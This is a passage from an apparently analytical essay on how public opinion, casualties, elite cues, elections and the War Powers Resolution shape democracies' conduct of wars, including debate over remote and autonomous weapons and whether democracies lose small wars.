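By June 2006, about 55 per cent of Americans still expected eventual success in Iraq, but about 60 per cent disapproved of how Bush was handling the war. Klarevas concluded that people can expect to win a war and still think it isn't worth fighting. Gelpi and Reifler replied that their theory was about changes in opinion rather than levels. Since October 2004, optimism had fallen by 10 points and disapproval had risen by the same amount. They added that disapproval had not become a demand to leave: 47 per cent wanted the troops home as soon as possible, and 50 per cent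 wanted them to stay until Iraq was stable.

The matching 10-point changes are weak evidence for either side. Deaths rose by a factor of about 2.5 over the same period, which alone would lower support by about 6 points on Mueller's curve. It is also unclear whether expecting success leads people to support a war or the reverse, because people who back a war for other reasons may tell pollsters that it will succeed.

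### The purpose of the war

Bruce Jentleson argued in 1992 that Americans judge a military operation by its main objective, and that they are more willing to use force to restrain a state that is attacking the United States or its interests than to change who governs another country. He gave two reasons for this. International law permits resistance to an attack but not interference in another state's internal affairs, and it is easier to tell whether an army has driven back an invader than whether it has pacified a country. In later work with Rebecca Britton, he found that humanitarian missions such as famine relief were also popular.

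Eichenberg (2005), in *Victory Has Many Friends*, tested the idea on 1,092 poll questions about 22 episodes between 1981 and early 2005 in which the United States used, threatened or considered force. He classified each question by the purpose stated in its wording, regardless of what the government was saying at the time.

| Purpose in the question | Average support | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining an aggressor | 64% | 317 |
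| Humanitarian relief | 61% | 31 |
| Restraint mixed with political change | 57% | 120 |
| Changing or propping up a government | 48% | 484 |
| Peacekeeping | 47% | 121 |

Two conflicts in Central America help to separate the effect of a war's purpose on public support from the effect of its losses. In the 1980s the United States backed the government of El Salvador and the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Few Americans died, but average support for military involvement was only 31 and 32 per cent. Americans also died in the invasions of Grenada and Panama and in the Gulf War of 1991, yet the public strongly approved of all three.

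The invasions of Panama and Grenada are hard to explain by purpose alone, since both removed a government. Jentleson attributed support for them to a "halo" from their success. Purpose also does not easily explain why opinion changes during a war. Average support for the Iraq War fell from 72 per cent during the invasion to 50 per cent afterwards. More plausibly, purpose sets the initial level of support and events then change it, which is close to Eichenberg's own conclusion.

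A war's purpose may also be a proxy for its expected losses and chances of success. When a pollster asks about intervening in a civil war, people may think of a long and bloody failure like Vietnam and react to that prospect rather than to the war's purpose. Eichenberg raised this possibility, and Jentleson conceded part of it.

The RAND study used individuals' answers to compare the importance of these beliefs more directly. People were more likely to support an operation if they expected success or few casualties, but the belief that the United States had important interests at stake mattered most. Only about three in ten Americans saw vital interests in Haiti before the 1994 intervention, and about four in ten would support ground troops in combat in Haiti, Bosnia or Kosovo. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, support for military action in Afghanistan approached the eight in ten typical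 of the Second World War.

Larson and Savych concluded that the public is not "defeat phobic" when it sees little at stake. In the peace operations of the 1990s, people cared more about avoiding casualties than avoiding defeat. This limits the expected-success thesis, whose main evidence came from a war that many Americans thought important. It also helps explain the different reactions to Mogadishu and the helicopter in Iraq. Their statistical models are less conclusive about Somalia. The models correctly predicted whether someone wanted to escalate or withdraw in slightly more than 60 per cent of cases, but guessing that everyone wanted to withdraw would have been right for 64 per cent of the people in ABC's poll after the firefight.

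### What politicians say

Few people follow a foreign war closely enough to judge its stakes or prospects for themselves. Many instead rely on elite cues, which are signals from politicians and other prominent figures. The president makes a case for the war, other leaders endorse or attack it, and the news media report roughly the range of views those leaders express. Citizens tend to accept arguments from their own side. The public mostly goes along with leaders when they agree and splits by party when they don't.

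If citizens take cues from their party's leaders, the best informed should be the most divided over a war, because they know best what their own leaders think. If citizens were simply reacting to the facts of the war, the best informed should reach similar conclusions whichever party they supported. The RAND study found that better-informed members of each party were more likely to share their leaders' positions. Larson had earlier found that support for the wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf, and for the mission in Somalia, closely followed the level of agreement among political leaders.

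Adam Berinsky took this argument furthest in his 2009 book *In Time of War*. He accepted that direct attacks such as Pearl Harbor change opinion, but argued that support otherwise mostly follows the "ebb and flow of partisan and group-based political conflict". He found that many Americans did not know even roughly how many of their soldiers had died in Iraq, and that telling them the number did little to change their support for the war.

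That is strong evidence against the idea that people keep a running count of deaths and adjust their views to it, but weaker evidence that deaths don't matter, because someone can have a fair sense that a war is going badly without knowing the toll. In the surveys from Afghanistan, demand for withdrawal rose in the week after a soldier's death. That rise is hard to explain by cues from politicians alone, since they seldom change their positions that fast.

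Iraq is also awkward for Berinsky's theory, because many ordinary Democrats opposed the invasion even though leading American politicians had voiced very little opposition to it. According to Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about current events, Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino argued that some of these Democrats took their cue from foreign leaders whose opposition was widely reported. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher who can choose from critics around the world can find a cue for almost any opinion.

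Politicians also respond to events. A war is much easier to attack when it is going badly, so a split among leaders may be partly a result of failure. *Reality Asserts Itself* (Baum and Groeling 2010) offers a sensible way to reconcile the two accounts. Early in a war, the president knows far more than the public and can shape their view of it. As the war goes on, people learn more from other sources, and events count for more.

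The American war with Iran in 2026 shows that presidents do not always have this early advantage. More Americans opposed the war than supported it before it began, and opposition became a clear majority during six weeks of bombing. Hurley's *Does U.S. public opinion support President Trump on the war in Iran?* (2026) reports that battlefield developments did not change these numbers. It attributes the lack of a rally partly to polarization, which makes it hard for a president to win support from the other party. But President Donald Trump had also done little to prepare the public, and his administration announced five aims at once, from destroying Iran's missiles to encouraging Iranians to overthrow their government. The case therefore supports Jentleson and Berinsky about equally.

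### Is casualty aversion a myth?

All these accounts assume that people weigh losses against something else, but many American leaders believed that the public would hardly accept losses at all. Henry Kissinger said in 1999 that America was "not willing to take any casualties". Politicians spoke of the "Dover test", named after the air force base in Delaware where soldiers' coffins arrive. From 1989 the Defense Department barred the media from covering those arrivals.

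Richard Lacquement, a US Army officer who taught at the Naval War College, argued in *The Casualty-Aversion Myth* (2004) that the belief that the American public would not accept casualties was wrong and harmful. He wrote that the public would accept them for a wide range of purposes if leaders explained the need, and warned that the myth led adversaries to misjudge the United States. Eichenberg cites a possible example, Janet Gross Stein's argument that Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 partly because he thought Americans feared casualties too much to respond with large-scale force.

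Some of Lacquement's evidence is weaker than it looks. He relied in part on a survey from 1998 and 1999 in which Feaver and Gelpi asked 1,001 members of the public for the highest number of American deaths they would accept in each of three hypothetical missions. The average answers were 6,861 to stabilize a democratic government in Congo, 20,172 to defend Taiwan against China, and 29,853 to keep Iraq from getting weapons of mass destruction.

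But a few very large answers can greatly raise an average. If 99 people say 500 and one says three million, the average is about 30,500. As Klarevas pointed out, the median answer for Iraq was 500, so half the public would accept no more deaths than that, and the most common answer was 100. Only a quarter would accept more than 5,000. The question also listed the American death tolls of past wars, up to about 400,000 in the Second World War, which may have encouraged large answers.

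The misleading average may have had consequences. In early 2002, a senior Bush administration official spoke approvingly of this research to the journalist Nicholas Lemann. The United States invaded Iraq about a year later, and public support for the war fell below half at around 1,500 deaths. Lacquement was right that the public does not demand bloodless wars, since a median of 500 is well above zero. But a government that planned on the public accepting 30,000 deaths would have been badly mistaken.

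### Who bears the losses

Edward Luttwak and the sociologist Charles Moskos both traced Americans' intolerance of casualties to the families that soldiers come from. Luttwak thought Americans had become intolerant because parents had fewer children to lose. Moskos thought it was because the children of the elite no longer served. In his view, a country accepts losses only when its privileged classes share them, because their service shows that the cause is worth dying for.

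Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in *Drafting Support for War* (2011) that Americans in a survey experiment were less supportive of a war if the army would draft people to fight it, largely because they were concerned for themselves and those close to them. This fits Kant's argument that citizens hesitate when they would have to do the fighting. If Moskos was right, a draft that reached rich families should instead make the public more willing to fight. A short imaginary scenario cannot fully test his claim, though, because he was describing what happens after the children of prominent families have gone to war.

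Joseph Vasquez's *Shouldering the Soldiering* (2005) found that in real conflicts, democracies with conscript armies suffered fewer casualties than democracies with volunteer armies. Vasquez argued that leaders take more care to avoid losses when conscription exposes politically influential families to them. The comparison does not rule out the possibility that countries with conscripts entered less dangerous conflicts or sent volunteers to the dangerous ones.

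A volunteer army spreads the danger less evenly. Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen showed in *The Casualty Gap* (2010) that poorer and less educated American communities had lost a disproportionate share of soldiers in the wars since Korea. They also found that people became less willing to accept casualties when they learned of this inequality. Most people don't know about it, so unequal losses may make a war easier to sustain. The communities that lose the most soldiers often have the least political influence, while more influential people have little personal reason to object.

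### If no friendly soldier died

The explanations have different implications for a war in which a government's own soldiers are safe. If expected success determines how many deaths people will tolerate, failure should matter less when none of those soldiers are dying. Voters might still blame a president for losing, but they would have less reason to demand withdrawal, so a hopeless war could go on longer.

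If purpose matters most, wars to change a foreign government should start out unpopular, as American involvement in El Salvador and Nicaragua was. Lower expected losses might still make such wars less unpopular, because some of the dislike probably comes from fear of losses. In Eichenberg's polls, average support was 61 per cent for air or missile strikes and 48 per cent for sending troops. Some of that 13-point gap may exist because pollsters asked about troops in less popular conflicts, but an operation's risk still affected support after he controlled for its purpose.

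On the elite-cue account, the result depends on whether politicians object. Deaths give them a chance to object and bring the war back into the news, so a war without deaths should produce fewer critical cues. Politicians could still divide over the war's aims, its cost or the president who started it. The self-interest that Horowitz and Levendusky found would largely disappear if machines did the fighting and nobody faced a draft. There would also be no unequal losses for people to resent.

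Foreign deaths can also reduce public support for a war. *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action* (Johns and Davies 2019) reports four survey experiments in the United States and Britain. Support for using force was always lower when more foreign civilians died, though the effect was only moderate. This fits Merom's view that harsher methods reduce a government's support at home.

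## How public opposition reaches the leaders who decide

In November 2006, with most Americans against the Iraq War, President George W. Bush's party lost control of both houses of Congress. Two months later, Bush announced he was sending about 20,000 more troops. Congress passed a timetable for withdrawal, Bush vetoed it, and Congress then funded the war without one. Bush could not run for a third term, so voters could no longer punish him at the polls.

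Public opposition to a war can put pressure on leaders who want to stay in office. Voters may remove them, legislators may stop the war, and party colleagues or officers may turn against them. But public opposition often fails to reach leaders through any of these groups.

### Punishment at elections

War deaths seem to reduce the vote for incumbents. Getmansky and Weiss (2022), in *Interstate Conflict Can Reduce Support for Incumbents*, cite research by David Karol and Edward Miguel, who estimated that deaths in Iraq reduced Bush's vote in the affected states by about 2 per cent in the 2004 presidential election, which he still won.

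In *Battlefield Casualties and Ballot Box Defeat* (2017), Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen compared the rates at which American communities lost service members in Iraq and Afghanistan with Donald Trump's gains in 2016 over Mitt Romney's 2012 results. Trump gained more where the death rate was higher, even after they allowed for differences such as income, education and race. They estimated that modestly lower death rates could have given Hillary Clinton Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency.

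Trump won those states by 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points. Almost anything that moved one voter in a hundred could have decided the election, so the claim could be true even if deaths had only a small effect. But the correlation must be causal, which is harder to establish. About 7,000 Americans had died in the two wars, or roughly two for every 100,000 people, so most of these voters probably knew none of them. Places that send many people to war may also differ in ways that the researchers did not measure. It is also a little odd that voters angry about the wars would reward the party whose president had started both, although Clinton had voted to authorize the invasion of Iraq and Trump attacked her for it.

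The Israeli evidence is stronger because a surprise attack came between rounds of a survey. Pollsters interviewed urban Jewish adults in May and September 1973, ahead of an election due in October. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Israel pushed them back and ended the war holding more territory than before, but lost more than 2,200 soldiers. In November and December, the pollsters put the same questions to new samples. Getmansky and Weiss found that Prime Minister Golda Meir's popularity had fallen by 19 points and support for her Labor party by about 10. Hardly anyone had expected the war, so the people interviewed before and after it should otherwise have been much alike.

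That comparison measures the effect of the whole war. To isolate the effect of deaths, Getmansky and Weiss compared towns that lost at least one soldier in 1973 with towns that lost none, across four elections from 1965 to 1977. After the war, Labor's vote share fell 9 points more in the towns with deaths. This figure combines the 1973 and 1977 elections, and the estimate for 1973 alone is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. By 1977 Labor also faced corruption scandals and a new centrist party, which may have hurt it more in some towns than in others.

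Israeli voters were slow to punish the Labor Party for the 1973 war. Labor dropped from 56 seats to 51 in the December 1973 election but still formed the government. Prime Minister Golda Meir resigned in April 1974, after a commission of inquiry published its interim report, and Yitzhak Rabin, also of Labor, succeeded her. The opposition did not take power until 1977, more than three years after the fighting stopped.

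This was hardly a war of choice for Israel, and voters seem to have been angry mainly that the government was unprepared. The survey offered people 15 possible reasons for their vote, and only one, blaming Labor for the war, was consistently associated with switching parties. The gains went to Likud, the more hawkish party. Voters can therefore punish a government for its losses without wanting less war, and the leaders who replace it may be more willing to fight.

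Between elections, leaders can hold out against large majorities. In an October 2025 survey from the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel at War* series, 66 per cent of Israelis wanted the war in Gaza to end and 64 per cent wanted Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to resign, either immediately or after the war. No election was due for another year. The most common reason for wanting the war to end was the danger to Israeli hostages, so the opposition was not only to military deaths.

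### Leaders who are responsible for the war

Fear of punishment can also keep a war going. *The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco 2011) calls leaders "culpable" if they were in power when the war began, or if they took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. By this definition Lyndon Johnson was culpable for Vietnam, having been John F. Kennedy's vice-president, while Richard Nixon, from the other party, was not. Slides on Croco's work, produced for the National Academies, describe a dataset of 396 leaders in 85 wars. Culpable leaders were more likely than others to lose office if they failed to win, and more likely to end their wars on favourable terms.

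Suppose a prime minister is certain to lose office by withdrawing from a war now, but has a 20 per cent chance of winning it and staying in office by fighting for another year. Fighting on may be a terrible bet for the country and its soldiers, but another thousand deaths can hardly make the prime minister's own position worse. Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection". Prorok argued that this incentive makes civil wars less likely to end while culpable leaders are in power.

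Croco's work suggests that public pressure sometimes leads to withdrawal only after a new leader takes office, whereas the usual argument assumes that the leader already in office will give in. Charles de Gaulle fits Croco's pattern, since he ended the Algerian war and had no part in the governments that had escalated it before he came to power. Nixon fits it badly, because he could have blamed Vietnam on the Democrats and left, but he kept American troops there for four more years, and some 20,000 of them died.

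It is also unclear how much of culpable leaders' better results comes from greater effort, because leaders who start a war tend to pick one they expect to win. Croco controlled for the balance of forces and for whether a country had joined the war voluntarily, but leaders may know things about their prospects that these measures don't capture.

### What politicians expect voters to do

Leaders who expect to be punished for an unpopular war can stay out of it. Election results can't show which wars were avoided this way, so Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, ran an experiment on current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

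In an experiment, politicians read a scenario in which ten armed men came through a tunnel from Lebanon to take hostages. Israeli soldiers caught some of the men, but the others escaped, and the government was considering sending special forces and planes to attack their bases. The attack might lead to Israeli deaths and a larger conflict. Some politicians, chosen at random, read that more than 75 per cent of voters favoured the attack, while others read that more than 75 per cent opposed it. Those who read that the public was in favour were more willing to attack. When asked separately, the politicians expected heavy political damage from going to war against the public's wishes or refusing a war the public wanted.

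According to the *Supplementary Information For "Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies"*, 87 politicians took part, 30 per cent of those whom the researchers could contact. The sample was unusually good in one respect, since 43 per cent had been ministers or deputy ministers. But comparing two groups of about 43 people gives a margin of error of some 20 points, so the experiment is better evidence that opinion matters than of how much it matters. About three-quarters of the politicians had left the Knesset and had no seat to lose, so they may have answered out of habit, or because they think a democracy should follow its voters. The scenario was also unusually clear, with lopsided polls and street protests, whereas opinion on a real crisis is often divided and changeable.

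Voters can influence policy earlier, by choosing leaders who share their views. In the same study, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo asked Israelis and Americans to choose between imaginary parties or candidates with randomly assigned characteristics. Security policy affected their choices as much as economic or religious policy, and much more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. This influence is limited because voters can choose a dove without knowing what war that politician will face in office.

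Later research found that politicians and officials responded less consistently to public opinion on a graver decision, the use of nuclear weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American officials. Reading that the public favoured nuclear strikes on Iran made participants more willing to endorse such strikes. In a scenario about North Korea, reading about public support had this effect on the British officials but no clear effect on the parliamentarians or the American officials.

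Leaders in real crises don't have polls they can rely on, so they act on what they believe the public will accept. Lacquement gave the example of Afghanistan in late 2001, when polls showed Americans ready for heavy losses. Yet an adviser to senior Pentagon officials said that worry about casualties had led the administration to rely on air power and small numbers of commandos. If the adviser was right, the administration was restraining itself for the public's sake even though the public had not asked it to.

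### What officers and civilian leaders will accept

Casualty aversion can also begin inside the government. Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi's survey of how many American deaths people would accept also covered 623 military officers and 683 prominent civilians who had never served. Lacquement gives the average answers:

| Mission | Officers | Civilian elites | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilize a democratic government in Congo | 284 | 484 | 6,861 |
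| Keep Iraq from getting weapons of mass destruction | 6,016 | 19,045 | 29,853 |
| Defend Taiwan against China | 17,425 | 17,554 | 20,172 |

Lacquement took the gap between the public and the other groups as evidence that the public is braver than its leaders. But a few very large answers inflated the public's averages, so the gap may be much smaller than it looks.

Officers and civilian elites accepted almost the same number of deaths for Taiwan, but for Iraq the civilians accepted three times as many as the officers did. Officers seem to have been less convinced than civilians that some missions were worth the losses, rather than averse to losses as such.

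An Independent Institute review of Feaver and Gelpi's book *Choosing Your Battles* describes a similar division over the use of force. Civilians were more willing than officers to intervene, but also more willing to limit how much force the military used. Once in a war, officers wanted to use everything they had. Veterans in civilian life thought like officers, so Feaver and Gelpi expected more interventions like those in Haiti and Kosovo as the number of veterans among American politicians fell.

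Officers can act on their doubts about a mission even when the public is not paying attention, because leaders rely on officers for plans and estimates of losses. Generals who expect a mission to go badly can ask for more troops than the president wants to send, or let their doubts reach Congress. The military is therefore a separate check on leaders, though one that voters do not control.

### The War Powers Resolution

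The US Constitution divides control of the military between Congress and the president. On 7 November 1973, after years of war in Vietnam, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto to limit the president's use of force without its approval. It works as follows:

1. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent.
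2. A 60-day clock starts when the president submits this report, or when it was due if the president fails to submit one.
3. When the time runs out, the president must stop using those forces unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation or extended the deadline, or is physically unable to meet. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.

If Congress cannot agree on what to do about a war, the president can normally carry on. The second and third steps are supposed to reverse this under the War Powers Resolution, so that the war ends if Congress is deadlocked. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* sets out both steps in more detail.

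Congress has never successfully used the War Powers Resolution to end a military campaign, according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*. Presidents often describe their reports to Congress as "consistent with" the Resolution without citing the provision that starts its 60-day clock, a practice that Lawfare (2026) calls "a familiar executive branch dodge". Federal courts have generally stayed out of these disputes, especially when members of Congress bring the case (Defense One, 2026). Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress has in effect had to pass a bill to order troops home, and the president can veto that bill.

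The Resolution may still make presidents more cautious. In 2013 President Barack Obama asked Congress to approve strikes on Syria after a chemical attack there. Congress did not act, as the National Constitution Center records, and Obama did not order the strikes. The episode is only partly a success for Congress, because a Russian offer to remove Syria's chemical weapons gave Obama an alternative to strikes. But few Americans would have been in danger, so the case is an exception to the idea that legislators matter only when soldiers are at risk.

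### Libya, 2011

Two years earlier, Obama had taken the opposite course in Libya. In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing the forces of Muammar Gaddafi, the country's leader, who was fighting a rebellion. Congress had not authorized the campaign when the 60 days ran out in May, but American aircraft, including drones, kept flying.

The administration argued that the operation had never amounted to "hostilities", so the clock had never started. In its report to Congress, quoted in E-International Relations' *The Remote Warfare Paradox*, the administration said the operation involved no sustained fighting, no exchanges of fire, no ground troops and no "US casualties or a serious threat thereof".

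Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this position before the Senate on 28 June, in testimony published as *Libya and War Powers* (2011). He said that Congress had never defined "hostilities" and that the history of the law did not settle the word's meaning. In his view, an operation fell outside the term when the mission was limited, American troops had little exposure, the risk of escalation was low and the military means were limited. Only the last condition has much to do with the damage the bombing does to others.

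Senator Richard Lugar then asked whether American forces were in an "armed conflict". In his written answers, *Questions for the Record* (2011), Koh said that under international law they were. His reading made "hostilities" narrower than "armed conflict", although the House committee that wrote the Resolution had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it considered "hostilities" somewhat broader.

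Lawfare reported that Koh accepted Congress's power to set a time limit but argued that the 60-day limit did not apply to a war in which the people doing the bombing were fairly safe. The journalist Charlie Savage reported that Obama had overruled lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments who disagreed. The House of Representatives refused both to authorize the operation and to cut off its funding, and the bombing continued until rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

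Later administrations used similar reasoning. In 2019 President Donald Trump's officials said refuelling Saudi jets and sharing intelligence for the war in Yemen did not count as hostilities. In Trump's second term, officials said the same of lethal strikes on boats they said were carrying drugs, citing the lack of risk to American personnel. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, points out that officials also described the strikes as part of an armed conflict.

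Presidents can avoid the War Powers Resolution more easily when soldiers are safe, but they have also used other arguments to avoid it. The Washington Examiner's *The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act's constitutionality* notes that the bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999 lasted 78 days. Bill Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had authorized the campaign by funding it. In the 2026 war with Iran, the administration admitted that hostilities had begun on 28 February, but told Congress on 1 May that they had "terminated" with a ceasefire on 7 April. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) rejects this claim, and votes in Congress did not settle the dispute.

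### Extending the law to remote and autonomous force

The simplest fix would be to define hostilities by the force a country uses rather than the danger to its soldiers. In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would have covered lethal force "deployed remotely". It would also have shortened the deadline to 20 days and automatically cut off money for operations that Congress had not approved. The bill did not pass. Ruhl also argues for amending and strengthening the Resolution in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (2026).

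Schleusener, in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, proposes four other changes:

- The legal authority to use semi-autonomous lethal systems would expire every two years unless Congress renewed it.
- Agencies would have to publish plans to prevent civilian harm before using new remote or AI-enabled weapons, and an independent inspector general would review them.
- A named person would have to authorize each lethal action and record the reasons.
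- The government would have to disclose attacks on civilian vessels within a fixed time.

These rules would make it easier to find out who ordered an attack and why, but most of them would do little to stop a war. The Libyan campaign lasted seven months, so a two-year limit might never have applied to it. Naming a responsible person is also less useful when the weapon is autonomous, because the officer who activates it can sign for that decision without knowing which target it will select.

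Most presidents since Nixon, including Trump, have called the War Powers Resolution unconstitutional. There is also a practical case for flexibility. Limited remote strikes give a president an option between doing nothing and sending an army, and a president who needed a vote for each strike might wait too long or choose something larger. Potter, in *Four Trends That Could Put the Democratic Peace at Risk*, concedes that a superpower may need a president with some freedom to act abroad. But he argues that democracies do better in conflicts because their institutions force leaders to choose their fights carefully. Leaders benefit immediately from escaping those limits, while the harm to the country from bad choices comes later.

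Congress would still have to enforce a new definition of "hostilities". Representatives would neither approve the Libyan war nor cut off its funding, though they had the power to act under any definition. The automatic funding cut-off is therefore the most important part of the 2021 bill, and probably the hardest to pass, since any president would have good reason to veto it.

Parliaments elsewhere can lose control when others do the fighting. In 2015 the Dutch parliament allowed the government to give non-lethal aid to moderate armed groups in Syria, on condition that it received regular updates. In 2018 the newspaper *Trouw* revealed that more than 20 militias had received trucks, uniforms and other supplies worth 25 million euros, according to E-International Relations. Some had abused human rights, and Dutch prosecutors had labelled one a terrorist organization. The foreign ministry then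 classified the programme. A rule requiring parliament's approval for every use of force would not have helped, because parliament had approved the aid without knowing what it involved.

### Governments without free elections

People other than voters can also remove a leader. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks, a researcher on the Knesset experiment, divided autocracies by whether anyone inside the regime could remove the leader. In some, senior party members or officers can dismiss a leader who fails. In others, the leader controls promotions and the security services so thoroughly that potential rivals cannot safely organize.

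Weeks found that autocracies run by a civilian party were about as cautious as democracies in starting conflicts. Military juntas were more aggressive, which she attributed to officers' greater faith in force. Leaders who answered to nobody were also more aggressive and were more likely to survive a defeat. In 1982 Argentina's generals removed their president, Leopoldo Galtieri, within days of losing the Falklands War. Saddam Hussein lost far more men in Kuwait in 1991 and ruled Iraq for another 12 years.

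Croco and Weeks (2016), in *War outcomes and leader tenure*, combined this idea with Croco's work on responsibility. They argued that the effect of a war's outcome on a leader's career depends on whether people blame the leader for the war and whether anyone has the means to remove that leader. Researchers had disagreed about whether outcomes matter more to the careers of democratic or autocratic leaders, which Croco and Weeks considered the wrong question. Potter similarly observes that the autocracies most tightly constrained by their institutions behave much like democracies in conflicts.

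Leaders can be removed by force. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, reports that nearly one in four coup attempts since 1950 took place during a civil war. This suggests that leaders at war have reason to watch their own officers, though it does not show that wars cause coups, since weak governments are prone to both.

A party committee still differs greatly from an electorate, because its members want to keep power and their own children are often far from the front. They have good reason to punish a leader for a defeat or ruinous expense, but less reason to do so for deaths in a war that is going well. The argument about casualties therefore applies less readily to one-party states than the argument about defeat, and replacing soldiers with machines would probably change less for these governments than for elected ones. Where nobody can remove the leader,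 people who oppose a war can do little except revolt or refuse to serve. Even Vladimir Putin's government has had to offer large payments to recruit soldiers to fight in Ukraine.

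## Whether democracies lose more small wars than other states

Democracies have won about 93 per cent of the interstate wars they have started since 1815, a higher share than other kinds of state have won. This is the opposite of what one would expect if public opposition makes governments give up wars they could win, since democratic leaders have more to fear from the public. But many small wars are not interstate wars, so the figure excludes them. It leaves out the French defeat in Algeria, for example, because the FLN was a rebel movement.

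### Why democracies win the wars they start

*Democracies at War* (2002), by the political scientists Reiter and Stam, attributes this record partly to the initiative of democratic soldiers, but mainly to the wars that elected leaders choose. *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (Reiter 2010) restates the second explanation, known as selection effects theory. An elected leader who starts and loses a war is likely to lose office, so elected leaders attack only when they are very confident of winning. A dictator can use repression to survive a defeat, and can therefore start wars with worse odds. Elected leaders should also judge the odds better, because a free press exposes bad plans and officers can give unwelcome advice without fear of punishment.

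Two countries may have equally good armies and publics equally tolerant of casualties. If one attacks only when its chance of winning is at least 80 per cent, and the other whenever its chance is at least 50 per cent, the more cautious country will win a larger share of the wars it starts. The 93 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that democracies cope well with casualties. The fear of voters that is supposed to make democracies lose may instead keep them out of wars they would lose.

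Reiter's account of Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon shows this caution, though not quite in the way the theory requires. In May the Israeli cabinet voted 11–7 for an invasion, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought the majority too thin to act on. In June, after Palestinian gunmen shot Israel's ambassador in London, the cabinet voted 14–2 for war. In a poll that month, 77 per cent of Israelis said the war was definitely justified. Begin had clearly waited for political support. But the shooting did not improve Israel's chances on the battlefield, so the episode is weaker evidence that he had waited for better odds of winning.

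### What counts as a victory

Reiter and Stam recorded the Lebanon war as an Israeli victory because Israel seized territory and drove the Palestine Liberation Organization out of Beirut. Merom used the same war as one of his two main examples of a democracy losing. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the invasion achieved its military goals but the occupation that followed went badly.

Reiter defended judging wars by their military goals because researchers can agree more easily on whether an army took a city than on whether a country gained in the long run. He added that a long-term standard would also disqualify many autocratic victories, including most of Germany's conquests in the Second World War and Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in 1990. This is a good defence of the comparison between democracies and autocracies, but judging by military goals also means that the comparison reveals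 little about small wars, in which the stronger side can usually take the ground and the difficulty comes afterwards.

Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, found that the link between democracy and victory is no longer statistically significant when draws are included as a possible outcome. Democracies have started few wars, so a handful of cases can change the result. For example, a win rate of 93 per cent is about 14 wins and one loss, and adding three draws would lower it to 78 per cent.

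Vietnam is one of the draws that the original analysis left out. Downes argued that senior American officials knew in 1965 that escalation was likely to bring a long and costly stalemate. President Lyndon Johnson escalated anyway, partly because he thought that pulling out would cause a backlash and destroy his social programme, the Great Society. If so, fear of punishment at home helped push an elected leader into a war he was unlikely to win, whereas selection effects theory predicts that this fear keeps leaders out of such wars.

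Reiter replied that the escalation was popular and that which side started the war is debatable. He also thought the officials' accurate forecast supported the case for open debate. That last reply is not an adequate defence of the theory, which requires leaders to act on the odds as well as know them. *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War* (Reiter, Stam and Downes, 2009) continued the dispute. Michael Desch, who had reviewed major wars since 1815, concluded that regime type "hardly matters" and that factors such as military capabilities may explain results better. Even on his view, democracies do no worse than other states in wars between states.

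### Wars that drag on

The political scientists Scott Bennett and Allan Stam estimated in 1998 how each side's chances change as a war goes on, using interstate wars from 1816 to 1990. Democracies were more likely to win early. After roughly 18 months, autocracies had the advantage, and democracies became far more likely to quit and settle for a draw or a loss. Of the evidence from wars between states, this finding best fits the casualty argument, because support for a war falls as losses mount.

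Wars that last longer than 18 months are a biased sample, because the easy ones have already ended. If democracies start wars that they expect to win quickly, then any war still going after 18 months is probably one they misjudged, and they would do badly in it no matter how patient their voters were.

Nakao (2026), in *Democratic victory and war duration*, modelled two other possible reasons for the falling success rate. Elected leaders may be slow to surrender because voters would punish them for abandoning a commitment too hastily, or democratic armies may fight less effectively as a war goes on. If leaders are slow to surrender, many long wars are long because a losing democracy has not yet admitted defeat, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that democracies give up too soon. Nakao noted in an earlier draft, *Democratic Victory and War Duration* (2022), that the two explanations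 lead to similar predictions. The falling success rate alone therefore can't show which is right.

Eighteen months is also short for a small war; the war in Algeria lasted eight years. If the pattern in interstate wars carried over to insurgencies, democracies should lose to insurgents noticeably more often than autocracies do.

### Comparing democracies with autocracies

The political scientist Jason Lyall tested that prediction in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (2010). He noted that earlier research had overwhelmingly studied democracies alone, so it could not show whether they lose more often than autocracies. If democracies had lost 40 per cent of their wars against insurgents, for example, that would be a bad record if autocracies had lost 20 per cent and a good one if they had lost 60. Merom's case studies have the same limitation, since an autocracy in France's position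 might have left Algeria too.

Just adding autocracies would not have been enough, because democracies have typically fought insurgencies abroad as occupiers, while most autocracies have faced rebels at home. An occupier can withdraw and survive, but a government fighting at home may have nowhere to retreat to.

An invented example shows how misleading a simple comparison could be. Suppose every state, whatever its government, loses 60 per cent of the insurgencies it fights as an occupier and 30 per cent of those it fights at home. If democracies fight 80 per cent of their wars as occupiers and autocracies only 20 per cent, the overall rates of defeat are:

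- Democracies: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 per cent
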